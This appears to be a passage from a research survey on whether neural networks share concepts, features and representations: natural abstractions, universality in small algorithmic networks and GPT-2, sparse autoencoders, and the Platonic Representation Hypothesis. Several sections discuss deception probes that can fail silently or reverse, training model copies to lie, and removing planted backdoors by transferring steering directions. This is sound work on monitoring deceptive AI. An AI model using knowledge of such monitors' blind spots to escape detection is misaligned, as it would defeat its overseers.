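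Evidence that networks learn the concept "tree" counts against the view that an AI's concepts are entirely alien. But "human values" is a reflective concept and similar to several others, so this is only weak evidence about whether networks learn it. Testing AIs on concepts closer to values, such as harm, consent or what a user meant by an ambiguous instruction, would be more useful.

### What would count as evidence against convergence

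Minds that don't share concepts are easy to find. A person blind from birth has no visual experience of blue, and a spider cannot learn what a country is. Critics of the hypothesis conclude that minds converge only when they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. With enough such conditions, the hypothesis would reduce to the claim that similar minds have similar concepts, which is hardly worth testing.

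Differences in goals matter most for alignment. Two small programs might sort the same parcels, one by weight and the other by destination, though nothing in the parcels makes either grouping the natural one. If memory is limited, the first may never learn to group parcels by country, and the second may never learn which are heavy.

Defenders of the hypothesis have two replies. The first is that simple minds use only some of the natural concepts, while more general minds use nearly all of them. The sorting programs may differ because they are so limited. If they shared a warehouse and had to predict each other's movements, each would need the other's categories. This reply applies quite well to human values, because an AI that works among people has to predict what they do, whatever its own goals.

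The second reply is that a mind could do without natural concepts, but using them takes much less computation. A mind with unlimited computing power could simulate every atom and never think about trees. Such a mind is impossible in practice, so we should expect capable systems to use natural concepts.

Both replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute. If two systems fail to share a concept, a defender can always say one of them was too simple or had the wrong data. The claim that concepts are discrete gives a clearer test. If capable systems trained on similar data predicted equally well using a continuous range of different mixtures, like the mixtures of a gear's speed and temperature, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. It would be weaker evidence if systems with similar abilities kept dividing up the same situations in incompatible ways.

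Wentworth has always regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. But in a 2023 review, Chan and colleagues complained that nobody had run a major experiment on it nearly two years after he announced the project, and they thought ordinary interpretability research was making more progress on the question. They also warned readers not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for convergence, since no theorem showed that training leads systems to learn natural abstractions. In a later comment, one of them stood by the review's criticisms and described Wentworth's writing as "wildly more optimistic" than his own view.

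In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell point to several kinds of evidence that minds converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have picked out the likely meanings before they hear the words. Sparse autoencoders find directions in language models that people can recognise. Researchers can also merge separately trained networks, and large models show signs of representing data in similar ways. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that AI concepts are alien in general. But none of it measures mediation or redundancy, and most of it comes from people, or from networks trained on people's writing and photographs. An AI that learned from very different data might have less familiar concepts.

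A theorem about one training method comes closer to what the alignment plans need. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a method that gives related observations similar representations while keeping the overall distribution of representations close to a bell curve. They prove that, in a broad class of simple worlds, a network trained this way linearly represents the variables that drive the world. Each variable can then be read off as a weighted sum of the network's activations, which is much more useful than knowing only that the network contains the information. But the proof assumes that the variables change over time according to fixed rules with added noise, and human values are hard to describe that way.

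Natural latents may also be testable. According to Wentworth and Lorell's post on stochastic latents, researchers can look for them in a dataset by searching for three variables, each of which accounts for what the other two share. A researcher could apply the same test to a network's activations and then check whether a separately trained network has a simple equivalent. Reliably labeled photographs could be used to check the result for trees, but a researcher studying human values would first need examples that separate what people value from what they say, choose and reward, and people disagree about how to label those examples.

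## Carrying findings from one model to another

Interpretability researchers usually hope that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. This is a stronger claim than that the networks share concepts, since two networks could both have a concept of trees, or even of human values, and still store and use it in different ways. Chris Olah and his colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in image classifiers, and few teams could repeat such work for every new model. If the features and circuits are the same, safety researchers could instead study small or older models, which are cheaper to run, and expect their findings and tools to apply to the next frontier model.

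Universality is the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) offered it in *Zoom In* as one of three speculative claims about neural networks. They had found neurons that detect curves in four image networks with different designs, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned against matching neurons only by what they respond to, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would react to many of the same pictures. A better test would check whether the same weights connect the same features in each network.

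"Zoom In" says that if universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and find its entries in model after model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". The paper suggests that this would not be completely fatal to the research, just as biologists could still study cells if every species had its own kinds of organelle, though they would have less reason to study cells in general.

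Wrongly assuming that an old finding holds in a new model is riskier for a safety team than for researchers, who waste some time before they notice. Developers who rely on an old lie detector may never notice that it has stopped working, because they would see no alarms whether the detector was broken or the model was honest. In 2023 Olah expected universality to be true "to at least some extent", which is a good reason to look for familiar features in a new model but not to assume that they are there.

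### Function, algorithm and parts

Whether two networks have learned the same thing depends on what we compare. Suppose three people add 27 and 38. Ann writes the numbers down, adds the units, carries a one and adds the tens. Ben does the same on an abacus. Carla adds 27 and 40 and takes away 2. All three compute the same function, because they give the same answers to the same questions. Ann and Ben also use the same algorithm, but carry it out with different parts. Carla uses a different algorithm.

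Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, draw similar distinctions for networks and note that similarity at each level is usually a matter of degree. Ordinary safety testing compares only functions, and only on the tested inputs, so two models that pass the same tests may work differently and behave differently on other inputs. Researchers need the algorithms to match to reuse an explanation of how a model does something. They need the parts to match as well to reuse a probe or a steering direction unchanged, because both consist of numbers tied to specific neurons.

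### How small networks combine shuffles

Small networks allow a clean comparison because researchers can train many of them to answer every question correctly, so that all compute the same function. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses tasks from group theory, the mathematics of operations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations and shuffles. In the main task, a network receives two of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

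Mathematicians can represent each shuffle $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, a square table of numbers, in such a way that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks work in three steps:

1. Turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c=ab$.

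Adding hours on a clock is a simpler case, in which the matrices are rotations. To add 10 and 3, a network combines turns of 300 and 90 degrees, which leaves the hand at 30 degrees. Each candidate answer scores $2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the hand and that answer's position on the clock. One o'clock gets the highest possible score, 2, while four o'clock scores 0 and seven o'clock scores −2, so the network answers 1.

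The researchers studied two network designs on seven groups, with four random seeds (sets of random starting weights) for each, and concluded that every network used this method. But most groups have several sets of suitable matrices, called representations, and the networks did not all use the same ones. In 50 training runs on the five-object shuffles, with the same data and design, networks most often used two representations and sometimes more, and which ones they used varied from run to run. They also did not reliably learn the simplest representations, and often learned ones with five dimensions when four would have been enough.

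Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence against strong universality, the claim that all similarly trained models have the same features and circuits. They thought it supported weak universality, the claim that models follow common principles but fill in the details somewhat arbitrarily. If weak universality is true, a periodic table could still exist as a list of possible parts, from which each network uses a few. An inspector could use it to decide what to look for in a new model, but would still have to check which parts that model uses.

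Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same design on the same task but came to a different conclusion about the algorithm. In their account, each neuron helps determine whether the two shuffles together make a particular move, such as taking an object from slot 1 to slot 5. This happens only if the second shuffle moves the object to slot 5 from wherever the first shuffle put it. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where the first shuffle sends the object in slot 1. The second is minus the number for the slot whose object the second shuffle moves to slot 5. If the two slots match, the numbers cancel. If the total is positive, the neuron fires, which rules the move out, and a partner neuron with the signs reversed covers negative totals. Checking all 25 pairs of slots in this way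 is enough to identify any shuffle. The shuffles that all make a given move form what mathematicians call a coset.

To test this, the researchers deleted every neuron that did not fit the pattern, and 126 of 128 networks lost no accuracy. They also replaced the rule that sets negative totals to zero with one that takes their absolute value. Under their account, this should help because each neuron would then react to mismatches of both signs, and the networks' error did fall. The earlier account does not predict this improvement. The researchers found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest representation.

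Two careful teams disagreed about which algorithm the same small networks used, even though they understood the task completely and could test every input. Researchers need to agree on which algorithm one language model uses before they can tell whether another uses the same one.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The networks contain a small set of vectors, and the matrices from the earlier account rearrange these vectors among themselves, much as the shuffles rearrange objects. This finding partly combines the two explanations. Wu and colleagues then used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without running it on every input. The minimum is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but a poor explanation makes it too low to be useful.

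For the five-object shuffles, researchers used the better explanation to prove that 45 per cent of the networks were at least 95 per cent accurate. This is real progress, because the earlier explanations on their own gave no useful minimum. But the proof did not reach 95 per cent for the other networks, even though they all had the same design and task. The proof may be too loose for those networks, or they may differ in some way that it does not capture. Either way, researchers have to compute the guarantee again for each network.

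### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute over modular addition has moved further towards agreement. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions, so that 58 + 3 = 2. They focused on networks that arrange the numbers in circles. In what they call the clock algorithm, a network adds the angles of the two numbers. In the pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

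If $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle, the two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score falls to zero when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles that order the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three.

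Small changes in design decided which algorithm a network learned. When researchers varied the strength of the attention layers, networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention learned the clock. The switch came at a higher strength in wider networks. All of these networks added perfectly, so no test of their answers would have revealed the difference.

Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. The paper compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks work less exactly, with the neurons for each circle narrowing the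 answer down to numbers that are close together on that circle. Each circle orders the numbers differently, so only the right answer scores well on all of them. The researchers found this pattern in networks of several designs, with one to four layers and many dial sizes.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one of the clock networks published by Zhong and colleagues. For a single circle, the inputs to its first layer of neurons after attention formed a filled disc, as in the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the clock algorithm could exist but does not arise naturally, so these networks are no longer counterexamples to universality. But a simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus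 (the surface of a ring doughnut) in four dimensions. A torus can be flattened into the disc, so whether the networks count as alike still depends on how much detail one ignores.

| What one compares | Networks trained on modular addition |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same |
| General method | The same in the networks tested: several circles, each of which narrows the answer |
| Shape of the activations for one circle | A disc in three designs and a torus in a fourth |
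| Number of circles | Often three to seven, but about half the size of the dial in the simplest design |
| Choice of circles | Varies between training runs |

One could defend universality against any counterexample by describing the networks more vaguely. At the vaguest level, all networks that add correctly are the same. McCracken and colleagues avoid making an empty claim by deriving and checking predictions from it, such as how the number of circles should grow with the size of the dial. A safety team also needs a description detailed enough to predict whether a particular tool will work, but the general method does not determine which circles a probe would have to read.

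It is also unclear how many networks the agreement covers. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them in lines or complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Some of those curves may be mixtures of circles, which would fit the unified account.

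*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) traces the circles found in different networks to the rules of addition. Numbers have the same sum however they are ordered or grouped. A network that has learned these rules well enough should arrange the numbers along a closed helix, a loop that winds through many dimensions. Large language models also use circles for numbers, so the small experiments were a useful guide to what researchers might find in them. But lying to a user has no comparable symmetry, so these results give little reason to expect different networks to represent deception in the same way.

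### Matching neurons in five versions of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five versions of GPT-2. The versions had different random seeds but the same design and training data, which favoured a match. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activation correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens of text. With thousands of candidates, a good match can arise by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the average difference was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches averaged 0.8, against 0.2 for the mixtures, would qualify because the difference is 0.6.

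In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) qualified, compared with 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2. The threshold is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and a lower one would include more neurons. The qualifying neurons usually had a clear meaning. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to produce a number that could be a recent year. They also tended to have large weights, which suggests that they are important to how the model works.

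This result is strong evidence against universal neurons, meaning neurons that appear in every model, because a new random seed is about the smallest change one can make. It is weaker evidence against universal features, since one network might represent medical text with a single neuron and another with a combination of several, and this method would find no match. The result is still a problem for researchers who have returned to neurons as their unit of study. Even if they correctly describe every neuron in one model, they can't use those descriptions to look up what the neurons in another model do.

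### Two autoencoders on one model

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread over many neurons, which might make them a better way to compare networks. For this to work, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training autoencoders on the same model and data and changing only the autoencoders' random seed. In one case, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. The overlap was higher for autoencoders trained with the usual sparsity penalty than for a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of features active at once.

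There was only one model in this comparison, so the disagreement cannot be a difference between models. One possible explanation is that the model has far more features than either autoencoder can hold. If each found 131,000 at random from a common pool, an overlap of 30 per cent would imply a pool of about

$$\frac{131{,}000}{0.3}\approx 437{,}000$$

features. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the share of tagged fish in a second catch. The other possibility is that no single correct list exists, because many lists describe the activations about equally well, as with Smith's coloured shapes. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view, and recommend treating a list of features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the complete set that the model truly uses.

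Both explanations make it hard to test universality with autoencoders. If autoencoders for two different models shared 25 per cent of their features, that would be nearly as much agreement as Paulo and Belrose found between autoencoders trained on the same model, so it would be weak evidence that the two models differ.

### Moving a probe to another model

A probe's weights may not work on another model, because the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary. For example, if a probe with weights (2, −1) detects sentences about cats in model A, and model B is identical except that its two neurons are swapped, then the same probe for B must have weights (−1, 2).

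| Sentence | Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score in B with A's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept. | (3, 1) | 5 | (1, 3) | −1 |
| Two kittens fought. | (5, 6) | 4 | (6, 5) | 7 |
| The train left. | (1, 2) | 0 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Both buses stopped. | (4, 7) | 1 | (7, 4) | 10 |

In model B, the copied probe gives its highest score to the buses and its lowest to a cat. But anyone who runs both models on the same sentences can see that the neurons have changed places and change the probe's weights to match. Real models differ in more complicated ways, and often in size, so researchers fit a map from one model's activations to the other's.

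In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Alan Chen and colleagues used simple linear maps to move probes and steering directions between smaller and larger language models with little loss of performance. Starting from a small model's autoencoder also reduced the compute needed to train a large model's, though some kinds of feature transferred better than others. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues moved steering directions from one model to another to make the second refuse harmful requests or to turn off a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour.

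These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse tools, and they are hard to explain unless the models have a good deal in common. Transferred tools still need testing, because the quality of a map depends on the text used to fit it. If that text contains no examples of a model deceiving its developers, a close fit is weak evidence that the map will correctly transfer a deception probe from one model to the other.

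A team can also reuse the recipe for a probe and find the direction again in each model. This is not reliable either. One of Al Zami and colleagues' recipes for a lie detector worked on three models but not on a fourth, for which they had few lies to test. A small model can also fail to show a problem that a larger one has. A team that had tested only the smallest Gemma 3 would have missed that the conversation about chakras reversed a truth probe in a larger version.

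The next frontier model may differ from today's in design as well as size. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues pointed out that the vast majority of work in mechanistic interpretability had covered just three families of model, and called it a "somewhat open question" how far the findings apply to others. Some methods carry over to newer designs, but it is harder to tell whether the conclusions do, because few researchers have compared families directly.

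### What to recheck in a new model

A safety team can reuse its procedures on a new model without assuming that any two models are alike inside. These procedures include its code for training probes, its test questions, and its method of changing an activation to see whether the output changes. The team can also keep a list of features and circuits to look for, as long as nobody treats a failure to find one as proof that it is absent.

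Known failures carry over to other models better than successes do. If a probe reversed its meaning in one model, there is good reason to test for the same fault in the next, and the test wastes little effort if the fault is absent. A probe's success in one model justifies trying it in the next, but not relying on it there.

The team has to remeasure anything that depends on the model's own activations, including the direction, the alarm threshold, the effect of steering, and the false-alarm and detection rates. The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to check because honest replies are plentiful. Among 3,000 of them, a rate of 1 per cent would produce about 30 alarms and a rate of 5 per cent about 150, so a serious change would be obvious.

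The share of lies that the probe catches is much harder to check. The team could run the old model's lies through the new one, but the new model would be reading another model's lies rather than telling its own. Strong universality would be most useful here, because it would justify keeping the figure measured on the old model. Without it, the team needs new examples of deception from each new model, perhaps by training copies of it to lie, as Cooney and colleagues did with 13 models. Even those copies may not lie in the same way as a model that has learned to deceive on its own.

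## Whether large models converge on one picture of the world

Two models can agree about which things are alike even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. For example, both might place photographs of cats closer to photographs of dogs than to photographs of buses. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is about this kind of agreement. It proposes that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if they differ in design, training goal and type of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, images and texts are like those shadows, and models that learn from either should end up representing the world they come from in the same way.

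Some people who work on AI safety find the idea that models converge encouraging. If models approach an accurate picture of the world as they become more capable, and people already have a roughly accurate picture, then a very capable AI should divide up the world much as people do, and researchers could still expect to find human concepts inside it. Unlike the argument from natural abstractions, this one starts from measurements of trained models. But it extrapolates from models that resemble each other to models that resemble people, and from today's models to much stronger ones.

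### Counting shared neighbours

The numbers in two models' activations don't correspond one to one, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. Both models receive the same $n$ items, and for each item $i$ the researchers find the $k$ items with the most similar activations in model A, $S_A(i)$, and in model B, $S_B(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

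$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

Researchers compare an image model with a language model by giving the image model photographs and the language model their captions.

Suppose there are five captioned photographs and $k$ is 2. For simplicity, each model places them along a line.

| Item | Position in image model | Position in language model | Nearest two in image model | Nearest two in language model | Shared |
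|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 3 | cat, lion | cat, lion | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | 2 | dog, lion | dog, lion | 2 |
| Lion | 3 | 0 | cat, dog | cat, dog | 2 |
| Taxi | 7 | 7 | bus, lion | bus, dog | 1 |
| Bus | 8 | 8 | taxi, lion | taxi, dog | 1 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)=2/4=0.5$ on average, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. The score also ignores distances. If the language model put the taxi at 70 and the bus at 80, every item would keep the same neighbours, so the score would still be 0.8.

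### What Huh and colleagues found

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. For each photograph, it took the ten others that each model represented as most similar, and measured agreement between two models by how much their lists overlapped. Models that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks agreed more closely with one another. However, most of the 78 were small networks, and many of these had trained on synthetic images. Part of the trend may therefore come from differences in training data rather than in ability.

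To compare language and vision models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so they scored every pair of layers and kept the highest result. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, meaning the models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

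"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger models are also better able to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The paper proves that certain models would converge in an idealised world where every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it. Real photographs and captions lose some of that information. A caption cannot convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a photograph cannot easily convey the idea "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper therefore expects agreement to be limited by the information that the two kinds of data share, and it reports more agreement when captions are more detailed. It does not expect narrow, special-purpose systems to converge. It also notes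 that developers often try to build AI that thinks like a person, which could make models human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

With these limits, the hypothesis is weaker than the version people often repeat. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), for example, describes it as a universal statement about "any representation learning method".

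### Translating between text models without matched examples

Text models provide more striking evidence. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a whole text, and search tools use embeddings to find texts with similar meanings. Two models usually give the same sentence quite different embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it any text that both models had embedded.

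The Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim that networks with the same training objective and type of data, but different designs and datasets, develop representations so alike that a system can learn to translate between them without matched examples. It is stronger than the original hypothesis in that it requires closer agreement, but it covers a narrower group of models.

Translating between two models' embeddings without matched examples is like lining up two unlabelled maps of the same towns, one of them rotated. If the towns form an irregular pattern, only one rotation fits. The translation system learned from a million passages per model, with no passage in both sets. Its training rewarded translations that another network could not tell from real embeddings, that returned to the original embedding when translated back, and that preserved the distances between texts.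 The method can work only if the two models' embeddings form the same shape. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) shows that the problem is well-posed only when both models imply the same distances between the data.

The main test translated embeddings between five text models with 109 to 278 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in 20 directions. Without translation, matching worked almost perfectly in the six directions between three models built on the same earlier network, BERT, and almost never in the other 14. After translation, the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

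The text in these tests came from the same source as the training text, a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, the system still found the right match 60 per cent of the time when translating from the model Granite to GTR, but only 1 per cent of the time from GTR to E5. So these models organise everyday text in very similar ways, but the similarity is harder to use on specialised text. All five models are small by current standards and learned from human writing. Translating between two models also doesn't require anyone to understand either one.

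### From likeness among models to likeness to people

Convergence among models tells us little about how people represent the world. To conclude that converging models also come to resemble people, we need the further premise that people share the representation on which the models converge. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states this premise explicitly when it predicts that better models will resemble brains more closely "if biological brains share such a representation".

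Some evidence supports the premise. Huh and colleagues cite similarities between vision networks and brain activity, and between people's and models' judgements of which images look alike. They also show that language models, which learn about colours only from text, arrange them roughly as people perceive them. But Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that most conventionally trained vision models rely on texture where people rely more on shape. They add that better performance does not always make a model more brain-like, and that models usually miss some of what different people's brains have in common.

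Even a close match with people on the neighbour score would not show that an AI has a particular human concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot establish what a representation is about. For instance, an AI might group honest people with people who merely seem honest, and its neighbours would still match ours in nearly every test. The photographs in these tests mostly show things such as animals, vehicles and places, so the tests reveal little about concepts such as deception or consent.

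### Whether the trend holds up

Extrapolating to much stronger models relies on the trend that more capable models are more alike, and part of that trend came from how researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons why larger models can score higher without being more alike. Their layers are wider, which raises the score expected by chance on measures that compare all the distances between items at once. They also have more layers, so researchers who report the best match between any two layers are choosing from more scores, and the highest of 1,000 scores will usually be higher by chance than the highest of 100.

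To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that photographs no longer went with their own, and repeated the whole analysis many times. They then counted only the part of a score $s$ above a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceed:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

If the original score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125.

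They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart they are. In the example with five photographs, the taxi and the bus could move far from the animals without affecting agreement on neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly found that the trend fades as the test requires closer agreement in the similarity values.

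Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 photographs, the closest match to a taxi might be a bus, because there is no other taxi. In a collection of millions, an image model might choose a taxi photographed from the same angle, while a language model might choose a caption that names the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave*, using collections of up to 15 million items. The ten-neighbour score for a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. Scores for pairs of language models and pairs of vision models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the fall.

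Agreement between language and vision models stayed stable when the researchers enlarged the neighbourhood to 1 per cent of the collection. The models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions increased this agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not continue the original trend on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with vision less accurately than their average would have ($R^2$ between −1.75 and −0.58). The trend partly continued on the tests that Huh and colleagues had used for everyday language.

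In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that poor captions had hidden the trend. For 21 language models, they measured the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, 0.66 with careful human-written captions, and still 0.59 when they cut the human-written captions to a tenth of their length. Neighbour scores between language and vision models passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

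This is good evidence that the trend continues for broad agreement. But Herbst and colleagues used collections of only 1,024 items, so their result does not overturn the finding that fine agreement disappears in larger collections. They also found no significant correlation between agreement and ability in mathematics, so a model could become much better at mathematics without becoming any more like a vision model.

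Extending even a firm trend to superhuman AI would be risky. A model that learns from human writing becomes more capable partly by learning what people already know, so for a while it may become more human-like as it improves. To go far beyond people, it may have to make distinctions that no person has made. Measurements on weaker models can't show whether it will also keep the distinctions people make.

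### Shared constraints and shared data

Models could resemble each other without converging on a single best picture of reality. Bosch and colleagues explain the resemblance using the biological term *Umwelt*, the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, but does not see red. An artificial network's *Umwelt* depends on its training data, design and objective. Two systems will be alike to the extent that these constraints overlap.

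On the Platonic view, differences between models are mainly mistakes that better models will stop making. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that some differences will be systematic and useful, and will remain. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would represent the world as a person does, though they accept that some representations, such as one for solid obstacles, may be universal. Their hypothesis is plausible but hard to test unless researchers measure how much two systems' constraints overlap before measuring how similar their representations are. Otherwise, they can explain any similarity by an overlap in constraints and any difference by the lack of one.

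The most important overlap between models may be their data. Today's models learn mainly from photographs, text and code made by people, who chose what to photograph, from what distance, and what to write down. Satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments that people designed to answer their own questions. Some critics conclude that models are converging on the world as human records describe it, at a human scale. More data of this sort would cover more of that world, but would not show whether a system that learned from very different sources would arrive at the same picture.

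If these critics are right, it is easier to explain why today's models should resemble people, since the models learn from what people notice, but there is less reason to expect the resemblance to last. A system that learned mostly from its own experiments, or from sensors unlike ours, could move away from human concepts as it became more capable.

### Two theories of when models must agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical argument that convergence may be unavoidable. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if weighted sums of one network's activations, plus constants, reproduce the other's, and strongly aligned if individual neurons match, apart from rescaling. Their first theorem is that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for every neuron that the task uses.

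This follows from the way neurons replace negative totals with zero. Suppose two neurons in network A have totals $x$ and $y$, while two in network B have totals $x+y$ and $x-y$. Before negative totals become zero, each network's totals are weighted sums of the other's. Afterwards, A's outputs bend where $x$ or $y$ is zero, and B's bend where $x+y$ or $x-y$ is zero. No weighted sum can move these bends, so if both networks use them, their next layers can't be weakly aligned.

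The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's neurons match, where $m$ is the smallest number of neurons the task requires in that layer and $d$ is the number the layer has. If a hard task needs 80 neurons in a layer of 100, at least 80 per cent must match. A second theorem extends the result from the last layer to earlier ones, assuming that the networks have no redundant neurons and that their weights avoid certain rare combinations.

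Yamins and Nayebi conclude that, for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable. They leave testing whether real networks and brains meet their assumptions to future work. The earlier finding that few neurons in GPT-2 had close matches in other versions suggests that language models do not meet all of them. In transformers, the design behind most language models, the result covers only the attention and MLP parts, not the individual entries of the residual stream. Because the theorems compare networks on the same task and inputs, they would hold whether the similarity came from the world or from the training data.

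In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study the family of training methods that includes LeJEPA. These methods train a network to give related observations similar representations. They prove that the representations of separate image and text networks will match, up to a rotation, if each network learns from pairs of observations that are related in the same way in the underlying world. Two captions of one scene make a suitable pair, but two altered copies of one caption may teach the network about the caption's wording. The proof assumes an idealised world and perfect training.

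Their text model, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 for agreement with a vision model on the original benchmark, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. In most comparisons that used the same texts, pairs from the same scene gave closer agreement than altered copies. So neither scale nor the choice of texts fully explains how alike models become. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so these experiments don't show whether the agreement comes from the world or from human records of it.

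### One world or one training diet

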